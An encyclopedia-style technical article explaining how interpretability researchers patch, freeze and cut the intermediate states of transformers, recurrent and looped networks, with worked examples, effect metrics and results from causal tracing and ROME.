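# Temporally gated interventions on the intermediate computation of neural networks

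## The steps of a neural network's computation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations. In a temporally gated intervention, a researcher changes the network's internal state, or cuts one of its internal connections, during only some of these steps and lets the others run as usual. The steps during which the intervention is active are its gate, or its window if they are consecutive. By moving the gate earlier or later and observing the output, researchers try to work out where a network holds a piece of information, where it transforms that information, and when the information moves. The method is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Time here means the order of the steps, not clock time, and this order differs between network designs.

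### One prompt through a transformer

Training sets a network's weights, which are numbers that then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, and they last only for that run. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, uses "neuron" to mean a single entry in a vector of activations.

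*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should continue with "Rome". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each of the four words is one token (real models often split a rarer word like "Colosseum"). The model then looks up a vector for each token, so the prompt becomes a table $X$ with four rows, one per position, and hundreds or thousands of columns.

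This table then goes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer. Leaving out the normalisation that real models add, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, write a layer as

$$\hat X = X + \mathrm{Attn}(X), \qquad X' = \hat X + \mathrm{MLP}(\hat X).$$

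Each sublayer adds its output to a running sum at each position. This sum, called the residual stream, starts as the token's own vector.

Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_Q W_K^{\top} X^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right) X W_V .$$

The three $W$ matrices are weights, and $d$ is the width of the vectors they produce. The product inside the brackets gives a score to each pair of positions. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that sum to one, and each position then receives an average of all positions' states, including its own, weighted by those shares. A mask sets the shares for later positions to zero, so "in" can draw on "Colosseum" but not the reverse. Most models run several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel in each layer. The MLP sublayer works on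 each position separately.

After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position, "in", into a score for every token in its vocabulary. "Rome" should get the highest score. For that to happen, information about the Colosseum has to move from the second position to the fourth at some layer. The model may look up the city at "Colosseum" and then use attention to carry it to "in", or attention may carry over only the identity of the building, with the look-up happening at "in". The output is the same in both cases, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart has to find out what happened at which layer.

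### Depth, sequence and repetition

A "step" in a neural network's computation can mean one layer, one token position in the sequence, or, when the network sends its state through the same block of layers repeatedly, one pass through that block. The term is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which meaning is intended.

An ordinary transformer has a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

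$$h_{\ell,t} = F_\ell\,(h_{\ell-1,1}, \dots, h_{\ell-1,t}).$$

The function $F_\ell$ differs from layer to layer, and its inputs include the states at all earlier positions. Every layer can therefore update the state at "in" using information from "Colosseum". Information never flows to a lower layer or an earlier position, which matters a good deal for timing. For example, what layer 20 computes at "Colosseum" cannot affect layer 5 at "in". When the model generates a longer text, the computation for each new token starts again at the first layer.

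A recurrent network goes through the text one token at a time and keeps a single state vector. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, give the rule for two common kinds, the GRU and the LSTM, as

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = g(h_{t+1}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token, $f$ is the same function at every position, and $g$ turns the state into a prediction. (The "gated" in GRU refers to learned parts of the network, not to an experimenter's gate.) When this network processes "in", it no longer has access to the word "Colosseum", so any information it still has about that word is in $h$. For the transformer, Grant and colleagues write $\hat x_{t+1} = f(X_t)$, where $X_t$ is the entire history of tokens.

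Recurrent networks and transformers can learn to solve the same task differently. Grant and colleagues trained both to produce as many response tokens as they had been shown demonstration tokens. The recurrent networks kept a running count in their state. The transformers, which had only two layers, recomputed the count at each position from the tokens. A deeper transformer might keep a running count, because the proof that transformers cannot rely on one applies only to those with too few attention layers.

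State-space models combine two of the orders. They have a stack of layers, as a transformer does, but inside each layer a recurrent state takes over the job of attention. In a common form, layer $\ell$ computes

$$s_{\ell,t} = A_{\ell,t}\, s_{\ell,t-1} + B_{\ell,t}\, u_{\ell,t}, \qquad y_{\ell,t} = C_{\ell,t}\, s_{\ell,t},$$

where $u_{\ell,t}$ is the layer's input at position $t$ and $y_{\ell,t}$ is the result that it passes upward. Early models of this kind fix $A$, $B$ and $C$ after training. Selective ones, of which Mamba is the best known, compute them from the current input, so what the state keeps and what it lets fade depends on the token. The update is linear in $s$, unlike that of a GRU or an LSTM. For the experimenter there are now two things that one could call the state: $s$, which moves along the sequence within one layer, and the residual stream, which moves up through the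 layers at one position. To freeze one of them is a different experiment from freezing the other.

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times within one forward pass. Blayney and colleagues write a block of $k$ layers as $S_k(X) = B_k(\dots B_1(X)\dots)$, and looping means applying $S_k$ to its own output. They call each execution of a layer a virtual layer, so a model with 2 layers repeated 8 times has 16 virtual layers but only 2 layers' worth of weights. Some models put ordinary layers before the loop (the prelude) and after it (the coda). Some also feed the original input back in at the start of every pass through the loop, which is called input injection. Huginn-0125 does this, but Ouro does not. With or without input injection, attention operates within each pass through the loop, so information can still move between tokens.

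An experimenter can attribute a difference in behavior between the second and fifth passes of a loop to the state that entered each pass, because the weights and any injected input are the same on every pass. In a standard transformer, a difference between layers 2 and 5 could come from their weights, their incoming states, or both.

### Two meanings of "stored"

Training leaves the link between the Colosseum and Rome in the weights, where it remains whatever the prompt, even while the model completes a sentence about the Louvre. Information held in the state exists for one run only, and it can be present after one layer and gone after the next. Researchers use "store" for both, so the question "where does the model store it?" is ambiguous. Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, describe how to find where a model "stores the language of the prompt" by copying in activations from the Italian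 "Il Colosseo è dentro". They mean storage in activations, since no weight can record in advance which language the next user will write in.

Interventions on activations directly change a network's state but not its weights. Suppose that overwriting the state at "Colosseum" after layer 12 stops the network from answering "Rome". Then that state contained information that later steps needed. This information may be the city, or only the identity of the building, which later layers would use to look up the city. The result does not show that the weights of layer 12 store the fact.

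*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) distinguishes weight edits from activation edits by their purpose. Editing weights tests whether one can change the model, while editing activations tests whether one can control a frozen model as it runs. The distinction also has practical importance in looped transformers, because a lasting edit to the shared weights affects every pass, whereas a researcher can edit activations in a single pass.

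### Why reading the state is not enough

Researchers can try to follow information through a network without intervening on it, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier they train to predict some property from the activations at a given step. If a probe can predict from the state at "is", after layer 10, that the sentence concerns a building in Italy, that information is present there, but the model may not use it. The final position could get the information directly from "Colosseum", with the copy at "is" a by-product.

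A probe can also be accurate because it has memorised which word belongs to which class, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. Researchers therefore compare it with a control probe trained on random labels for the same words. This comparison guards against memorisation, but it cannot establish that the network depends on what the probe finds.

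*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) tested whether a language model uses a linguistic property, such as part of speech. It projected the directions along which a probe could read the property out of the model's state, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to whether the model used it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap at the level of individual features. The study tested Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few recognisable features. They ranked these features by how closely each lined up with a probe for truth, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. Twelve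 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features from this shared set flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for their match with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

Part of that gap arises because the shared features were chosen for their effect on the answer. The gap narrows to 12% versus 8.5% when the features are chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other. Even so, most of the features that the probe weighted most heavily were not the ones that changed the model's answer.

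Xun added the probe's direction to the state instead of removing it, using six Pythia models, each saved at eight points during training. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest saved point, but pushing the state along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. Xun tested only one type of push at one site per model, so other interventions on the same states might well have worked. The probe also succeeded when the models had barely begun to learn and the larger ones still answered near chance, so it may be picking up little more than the wording of the prompt.

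### From mice to language models

Neuroscientists had faced the same problem, since a recording can show that a brain area is active but not that behaviour depends on it. They had already begun to address it with interventions timed to particular parts of a task. Guo, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Flow of Cortical Activity Underlying a Tactile Decision in Mice*, trained mice to feel for a pole with one whisker and report its position by licking left or right. The task had a sample phase of 1.3 seconds with the pole in reach, a delay phase of 1.3 seconds in which the mouse had to remember its choice, and a response phase that began with a sound. The experimenters used light to excite inhibitory neurons, which silenced a small patch of cortex during either the sample or the delay, and surveyed 55 sites this way. Silencing the barrel cortex, which receives input from the whiskers, impaired performance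 most during the sample. Silencing a frontal area, the anterior lateral motor cortex, had the largest effect during the delay and biased the choice towards the silenced side. In other mice that learned the opposite pairing of pole position and lick direction, silencing the barrel cortex still impaired responses to the same pole position, and silencing the frontal area still biased licking in the same direction. This makes it much more plausible that the barrel cortex handled the touch and the frontal area the planned movement. The separation was imperfect, since silencing the barrel cortex during the delay still caused a slight impairment, and the inhibition took about 124 milliseconds to wear off. Earlier groups had used electrical stimulation with similar timing, but not to survey so many areas. A later mouse study, *Rapid suppression and sustained activation of distinct cortical regions*,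 silenced areas in four time windows, including the response phase.

Interventions on the activations of language models became common around 2020. Mueller and colleagues trace the first hints to 2017 and 2018, when Giulianelli and co-workers, for instance, used a probe's gradients to alter a network's activations. Mueller and colleagues credit the wider uptake to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which borrowed its method from medical statistics. A drug may act on a patient directly and also through a mediator, for example by causing headaches for which the patient takes aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated single neurons and attention heads of GPT-2, an early transformer language model, as mediators between prompt and output.

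In one experiment, researchers gave a language model the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%. To measure how much of this change passed through a given neuron, they ran the "nurse" prompt with only that neuron set to its value from the "man" run. Much of the effect passed through a small part of the network.

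Researchers can run a network repeatedly on the same input, changing a single activation to see its effect. Medicine can't make this comparison directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Each neuron in a transformer belongs to a particular layer, so choosing a neuron also determines when in the computation to intervene. Researchers now mostly use the term "activation patching" for copying activations from one run into another.

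## How a time-limited intervention is built and read

Let $h_t$ be the state that step $t$ of a network produces, and $h^*_t$ a state that an experimenter wants to put in its place. The gate $g_t$ is 1 at the steps where the replacement goes in and 0 everywhere else. The next step then receives

$$h'_t = (1-g_t)\,h_t + g_t\,h^*_t .$$

The index $t$ counts layers, positions or passes, depending on the network. Step $t$ computes $h_t$ from $h'_{t-1}$, so once the gate has opened, every later state may differ from the same state in an undisturbed run, even after the gate closes. A gate value between 0 and 1 mixes the two states, which weakens a signal without removing it.

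The experimenter also decides how much of the state to overwrite. In a transformer this can be a token's whole residual stream after a layer, the output of one MLP sublayer or attention head, or a single neuron. The choice affects what the experiment can show about timing. The residual stream after layer 12 contains everything that layers 1 to 12 have written at that position, so a large effect from overwriting it means that the information had arrived by layer 12. A large effect from overwriting only the output of layer 12's MLP, which is one of the latest additions to the stream, means that layer 12 itself contributed something.

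### Choosing the replacement

The usual replacement is a state from a donor run, the same network processing a different input. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used "Michael Jordan professionally played" as the donor prompt and the same words about Pelé as the recipient prompt. They copied single states from the Jordan run into the Pelé run and recorded how much the probability of "basketball" rose. Both prompts are English phrases about an athlete's sport, so their states differ mainly in who the athlete is. Patching therefore finds the parts of the network that respond to this difference and misses parts that do the same thing for either athlete, such as those that determine that the answer is a sport.

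Researchers used to create the recipient run by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping the subject for a similar one. In GPT-2 XL, restoring five adjacent MLP layers gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise but hardly any peak with a swap. Across window widths, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap. The strength of the evidence for one depth therefore depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the network into states that never occur in training, and recommended swaps. Sharma and colleagues followed that advice, and more recent work also uses matched pairs. For example, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, compared bar charts that differ by one tick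 in the height of one bar.

A donor state normally comes from the same step as the state it replaces. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, instead used a donor state from a later step in a looped transformer that follows chains of relations through a knowledge graph. They replaced the state of a relation's token in an earlier pass with the same token's state from a later pass on the same input. The network then skipped that relation and applied the next one. The swap changed only how far the computation on the token had progressed.

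Setting the state to zero needs no second run, but it removes everything the state contained, including information about the sentence's language and grammar. Replacing the state with an average over many inputs keeps what those inputs have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

A more selective replacement removes one direction. If $d$ is a vector of length 1, then

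$$h^*_t = h_t - (h_t\cdot d)\,d$$

is the state without its component along $d$. The replacement depends on the current state, so the experimenter has to compute it while the network runs. The result also depends on having found all the relevant directions. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, report a case in which removing one direction had no effect and removing ten did.

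Finally, the replacement can be an earlier state from the same run. To freeze the state after step $k$, the experimenter sets $h^*_t = h_k$ for every $t > k$, so the later steps still run but their changes to the state are discarded. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, call this operation "lock". They lock the tokens of an entity's name, such as "Angela Merkel", while the other tokens continue to change from layer to layer. They then look for the earliest layer after which they can do this without changing the answer; the next section gives the results.

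### Cutting a connection

An experimenter can also leave the carried state alone and change what a step reads from elsewhere. Write the step as

$$h_t = F_t(h_{t-1}, c_t),$$

where $c_t$ comes from the input or from other tokens. The gate now acts on $c_t$:

$$c'_t = (1-g_t)\,c_t + g_t\,c^*_t .$$

Setting $c^*_t$ to zero cuts the connection, and taking its value from a donor run replaces the message. In a transformer, the connection is often an attention link between two tokens. Liang and colleagues cut such links by setting the attention share to zero and rescaling the remaining shares to sum to one. Wang and Reid weakened or swapped the injected input in the looped transformer Huginn from a chosen pass onward and left the recurrent state as it was.

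Cutting can also show which route an effect takes. Sharma and colleagues restored a clean state in Mamba while holding the outputs of its recurrent component at their corrupted values. If restoring the state then helps less, part of its effect must pass through that component. Path patching applies the same idea to a single link. The experimenter changes what one component receives from another, while everything else that takes input from the sending component still gets the original value. Unlike ordinary patching, this can distinguish the case where A affects the output only through B from the case where A also affects it directly and B adjusts the strength of A's signal. Only the second case has a direct path from A to the output.

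### Four shapes of gate

Opening the gate at a single step, with $g_t = 1$ only for $t = k$, tests whether later steps use what the state contains at step $k$. Repeating the experiment for every $k$ gives a curve of the effect over time.

A sliding window covers several neighbouring steps to measure their combined effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) defines the result "at layer $\ell$" with a window of three as the effect of replacing layers $\ell-1$, $\ell$ and $\ell+1$ together. Readers of such a plot need to know the window's width because the axis shows only its centre.

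A gate that opens at step $k$ and stays open tests what the network still needs after that point. Combining it with freezing shows whether any processing remains. Using it to cut the input shows whether the network still has to read the source. In that case the gate must stay open, because a network that missed the input at one step could read it at the next.

The opposite shape is open from the start up to step $k$ and tests whether the network can do without its early computation. Hochman and colleagues use it to find layers that the model can skip when processing a name. They give the skipped layers the states of another name, such as "Bill Gates", while passing the output of each retained layer directly to the next retained one. If the model still answers "German" for Merkel's mother tongue, it did not need the skipped layers to process her name.

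### Why window width matters

Restoring one layer often has very little effect. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) reports only marginal effects from single layers, but a visible flow of information when patching two-by-two blocks of neighbouring states. The study avoided larger blocks because they might exaggerate the result.

In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of a window of 3, 5 or 10 adjacent MLP layers at the subject's last token, and compared the peak effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that sum, respectively. They offer two explanations. Restoring only layer 15 lets its neighbours keep adding corrupted information to the residual stream, while restoring a window stops them. The layers may also jointly perform a calculation that none can complete alone.

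The scale of measurement can also add to the surplus. Zhang and Nanda's three ratios use probabilities, which follow an S-shaped curve in the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and in the corrupted run the right one is 4 logits behind, so its probability is about 0.02. Restoring either of two layers alone adds 2 logits and raises the probability to 0.12, a gain of 0.10. Restoring both raises it to 0.50, a gain of 0.48, although each layer still adds only 2 logits. The scale cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a surplus of at least 20% across the metrics they tried, including differences in logits.

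A wider window locates an effect less precisely. Suppose that only layer 15 matters and the window covers five layers. Every window centred on layers 13 to 17 includes layer 15, so the plot shows a plateau five layers wide, which could equally come from several layers working together. A window of ten layers covers more than a third of GPT-J's 28. The experimenter can recover some precision by moving one edge at a time. If restoring layers 13 to 17 brings back the answer and restoring 14 to 17 does not, then the effect of the wider window depends on layer 13. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and widening the window only if these show small effects.

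Widening the window has a different effect when the experimenter overwrites a token's entire residual stream. If the stream is replaced after each of layers 13 to 17, only the last replacement remains at that token. The earlier replacements still matter if other tokens attend to this token in the layers between. In a network with a single state and no other tokens, replacing the whole state at every step of a window is equivalent to replacing it once at the final step.

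Windows over sequence positions have the same weakness as windows over layers. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical vision-language models, found that patching eight tokens around the answer gave the most stable curves over the layers. Larger windows sometimes gave smoother curves, but they did so by overwriting states unrelated to the question.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) varies the width of the patched window to test how widely a model spreads information across positions. The models predict sequences generated by a process and have to infer the hidden state of the process from noisy observations. Some of the patched windows included the current position, and others stopped just before it. Replacing only the preceding token had almost no effect. Longer windows had a larger effect, especially when each observation revealed little about the hidden state and the model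 had to combine many of them.

### Putting a number on the effect

Researchers compare the patched run with both the corrupted and the clean one. If $p$ is the probability of the clean run's answer, the indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 on the clean prompt, 0.10 on the corrupted prompt and 0.70 on the corrupted prompt with the patch. The corruption lowered the probability by 0.80 and the patch raised it by 0.60, so the indirect effect is $0.60/0.80 = 0.75$. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean probability. The value is negative if the patch lowers the probability further, and above 1 if the patch raises it past its clean level. When the corruption barely changes the output,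 the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes unstable.

A network that holds a fact unchanged over ten steps can show an effect of 1 at each of them, so an effect of 0.75 at one step does not mean that three quarters of the information sits there. A large effect also does not show where a fact is stored in the weights, as *Weight Patching* (2026) notes. Hase and colleagues had already found that the size of the effect at a layer barely predicted how well editing that layer's weights would change the fact.

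The choice of $p$ affects the apparent timing. Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 medium layer by layer on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The right answer's rank jumped at about layer 15 and its probability at about layer 17, where the logit difference between the right and wrong answers rose only modestly. They trust the logit difference most, because components contribute to it roughly additively. However, a patch that merely damages the model also lowers the wrong answer's logit, which looks like a partial recovery, so they suggest checking the two logits separately.

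Probabilities near zero also hide harmful components. Zhang and Nanda studied a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with one of two names. The corrupted prompt left the right name with a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and the test missed an attention head known to work against the right answer. Niu and colleagues avoid this problem, and also handle numbers that span several tokens, by using the difference between the log-probabilities of two complete answers in the same formula.

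### Restoring and corrupting

The indirect effect above comes from copying a clean state into a corrupted run. The experimenter can also copy a corrupted state into a clean run and see whether the model stops giving the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising, and stress that the two are not symmetric.

If restoring a state in a corrupted run brings back the answer, that state was sufficient, given everything the corrupted run still supplied. If corrupting a state in a clean run destroys the answer, that state was necessary, given that everything else stayed clean. When a component C needs both A and B, restoring only one of them doesn't bring back the answer because the other is still corrupted, so restoration misses both, while corrupting either one breaks the answer. When C needs only one of the two, restoring either brings back the answer,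 but corrupting either leaves the answer intact because the other takes its place.

Restoring a late step can hide the role of an earlier one, because a restored state reflects the results of the steps that produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head first copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". In a corrupted run, restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover the answer, but restoring the head's output alone is not. The head still matters, because the restored neuron output comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Corrupting the head's output in a clean run would show that the neuron depends on it.

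Niu and colleagues combined the two directions at different depths. They swapped the legend of a bar chart, so that the model read off the wrong bar, and then restored the original states at the legend's positions in an early layer. This moved the model back towards the original answer. The recovery weakened when they also reset the tokens that name the series in the question to their values from the swapped chart in a later layer. Resets at control positions had much smaller effects. The later reset shows that part of the legend's effect passes through the question's tokens. Layer-by-layer curves had already shown the legend's effect falling as that of the question's tokens rose, but independent routes could also produce this pattern.

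### A network with six steps

A small invented network shows how much the type of intervention matters. Given the digit 2, it adds 3 at step 5 and outputs 5 at step 6. Given the digit 4, it outputs 7, and this second run is the donor. The network has two versions, which give the same output for every digit.

Network H reads the digit $x$ once and holds it:

$$h_1 = x,\qquad h_2 = h_3 = h_4 = h_1,\qquad h_5 = h_4 + 3.$$

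Network R reads it again at every step that updates the state:

$$h_1 = h_2 = h_3 = h_4 = x,\qquad h_5 = x + 3.$$

In both networks, step 6 outputs $h_5$. A probe would recover the digit from either network's state after each of the first four steps, so we cannot distinguish the networks by reading the state.

| Intervention | Output of H | Output of R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Put in the donor's state after step 3 | 7 | 5 |
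| Cut the input from step 4 on | 5 | no answer |
| Freeze the state after step 3 | 2 | 2 |

The donor's state after step 3 is 4. Network H carries this 4 forward, adds 3 and outputs 7. Network R overwrites it at step 4 with a fresh reading of the digit 2, so the patch has no further effect. Cutting the input does not affect H, which last read it at step 1, but it leaves R with no value to add 3 to. Freezing replaces whatever steps 4 and 5 write with the old value 2. Both networks therefore lose the addition, even though R can still read the input, because the gate also discards the result of the new reading.

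Patching therefore tests whether the state carries the information to later steps. Cutting the source shows whether the network holds the information or recomputes it. Freezing shows when processing happens, if the experimenter tries several starting points. In both networks, freezing after step 4 still gives 2 and freezing after step 5 gives 5, so the addition happens at step 5.

Patching each step in turn would not have revealed the addition in H. The output is 7 whether the donor's state is patched in after step 1 or after step 5, because the donor's state has also become 7 by step 5. In R, the output is 5 for a patch after any of the first four steps and 7 for a patch after step 5. This change coincides with both the last reading of the digit and the addition, so patching alone cannot show which one matters. A patch that includes the last state before the output always succeeds because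 that state already contains the donor's answer. Sharma and colleagues found strong effects in late layers at the prompt's last token, which they call natural for much the same reason.

A mismatch in timing can produce an answer that neither run gives. If the experimenter takes the donor's state after step 5, which is 7, and puts it into H after step 3, the network adds 3 a second time and outputs 10. The result also depends on which steps the gate covers. Cutting the input during steps 1 to 3, instead of from step 4 on, leaves H without an answer and R at 5.

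Real networks are harder to sort into these two types. Liang and colleagues studied one looped transformer that adds the input $e$ again before each pass and one that receives it only at the start:

$$h^{(t+1)} = B(h^{(t)} + e) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h^{(0)} = e,\quad h^{(t+1)} = B(h^{(t)}).$$

The equations show which sources a network can reach at each step, but it takes an experiment to find out which ones it uses. The network on the left holds its intermediate result at the position where it will give the answer, although its equation looks like R. When the experimenters replaced the state at that position with the one from another example, the next result followed from the other example's intermediate result. The equation on the right looks like H, but each input token in that network still has its own state, which attention can read again on every pass.

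### Networks that defeat the tests

Suppose a network holds the digit and also reads it again. At step 5 it adds 3 to the newly read digit, or to the held digit if it can't read the input. Patching the held digit after step 3 gives 5, as in R, and cutting the input from step 4 on also gives 5, as in H. We might conclude from the patch alone that the network holds nothing useful, or from the cut alone that it never rereads. If we put the donor's digit in the state and also cut the input, this network outputs 7, which shows that it uses the held digit when it can't reread, while R still has no answer. A network that averaged the two copies would output 6 under the patch alone.

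Cutting the source is a poor test if the absence of an input itself causes damage. A network might hold the digit but still break down at step 4 because it has never received an empty input, and so look like R. A swap is a fairer test. If the experimenter replaces the 2 with a 4 from step 4 on, a network that holds the digit still outputs 5 and one that rereads it outputs 7. Wang and Reid used cuts and swaps on Huginn to distinguish these two cases.

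They also found a mixture of holding and rereading. After a swap, Huginn's old answer faded within about two passes through the block. Suppose a six-step network keeps a digit for two steps after last reading it and does the addition at step 5. If the experimenter cuts the input from step 4 on, the digit read at step 3 lasts until the addition, and the network would be mistaken for H. If the cut starts at step 2, the digit is gone before step 5, and the same network would be mistaken for R. The experimenter has to vary the start of the cut to see how long the state lasts.

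A cut can also fail to detect rereading. If another token has copied the digit before step 4, the network can read that copy at every later step. Blocking the original token then leaves the output at 5, so the network looks like H even though the state under study does not hold the digit.

Freezing can misidentify the step that performs a computation. If a network adds 3 at step 2 and uses step 5 only to convert the sum into a form that the output step can read, freezing after step 3 spoils the output and wrongly suggests that the addition happens at step 5. Hochman and colleagues allow that, in language models, a layer that an entity's name cannot skip may extract the fact from the weights, prepare the name for that extraction, or convert the extracted fact into a usable form. Freezing can also miss processing. If step 6 could add the 3 whenever step 5 failed to, the frozen network would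 still output 5, and the experimenter would not detect the addition at step 5.

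## Restoring and freezing states layer by layer in transformers

An experimenter can treat a transformer's layers as time steps and track one token's state through them. In factual prompts, that token is usually the last one of the subject, such as "le" in "The Space Needle", which the GPT models split into "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The model has processed the whole name by that token, and every later token can attend to it.

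### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, three times on prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicted "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. In the third run, they kept the same noise but restored the state from the clean run at one token after one layer, and let the model compute everything downstream from there. They did this for every token and layer on 1,000 facts that the model knew, with ten draws of noise for each.

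The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Meng and colleagues give this total effect as 18.6 percentage points. They report the indirect effect as a difference in probability, not as a share of the total effect. At the last subject token, the indirect effect peaked at layer 15 at 8.7 points, a little under half of the total. Their appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% at this peak, which would make the effect about 6.5 points. The last layers at the prompt's final token also had strong effects, as one would expect.

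The curve has a peak because the subject spans several tokens. Restoring "le" after layer 1 recovers little more than that fragment, since "Space" and "Need" are still noisy. Some layers later, the clean state at "le" also contains information about the rest of the name, so restoring it recovers much more. The effect falls in later layers because the final token's state already contains information from the corrupted subject.

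An average over 1,000 facts hides differences in timing between them. When Meng and colleagues chose the best layer at the last subject token separately for each fact, the restored probability averaged 19.5%, well above the value at layer 15, so different facts must peak at different layers. The token with the decisive state also varies. It was "Windows" for the maker of "Windows Media Player" and mainly "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died.

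To find which components built up the clean state, they restored the outputs of MLP or attention sublayers instead of the whole residual stream. Restoring single sublayers had almost no effect, so they used windows of ten adjacent layers. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP windows and 1.6 for attention windows. Attention mattered more at the prompt's final token, with a peak around layer 32. Ten layers are about a fifth of this model's depth, so the result can't locate the effect much more precisely than "middle layers". Even that is less certain than it seemed in 2022, because the MLP peak almost disappeared in Zhang and Nanda's swaps.

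### Severing the later MLPs

Meng and colleagues tested whether a restored state already contains "Seattle" or only identifies the Space Needle. They restored the clean state at the last subject token as before, but froze that token's MLP outputs at their values from the corrupted run.

With the MLPs severed, restoring a state in the lowest layers lost its effect, while restoring one in the higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Severing attention produced no such change. This resembles network H from the previous section, where a state inserted before step 5 still needs the addition, while one inserted afterwards already includes it. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs recall the fact. They proposed that each one takes in a representation of the subject and adds properties of that subject to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated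 sum to the final token.

The severed MLPs still add outputs that the model computed from a noisy name. More of these outputs follow an early restoration than a late one, so an early restoration would lose more of its effect even if no MLP looked anything up. This probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the attention outputs came from the same noisy run and severing them did not produce it. But the experiment doesn't show whether the middle MLPs retrieve the city or only prepare the name for later layers.

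### From states to weights

Meng and colleagues went on to test their account by changing the weights. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP as a table of keys and values. The key $k_*$ is the MLP's internal activation at the subject's last token, and $Wk_*$ is what the MLP adds to the residual stream in response. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" and then sets

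$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ records how keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying out gives $\hat Wk_* = v_*$, so the old key now returns the new value. Among all changes that achieve this, the formula picks the one that disturbs the other stored pairs least in the least-squares sense. On one standard set of facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after the edit. Meng and colleagues took the success of such edits as confirmation that middle MLPs store facts.

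Hase and colleagues pointed out that a successful edit at one layer is hard to interpret without a comparison to edits at other layers. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, editing should work best at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is large. They tested this on 652 facts in the 28-layer GPT-J by editing each fact at nine different layers. They measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation between success and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

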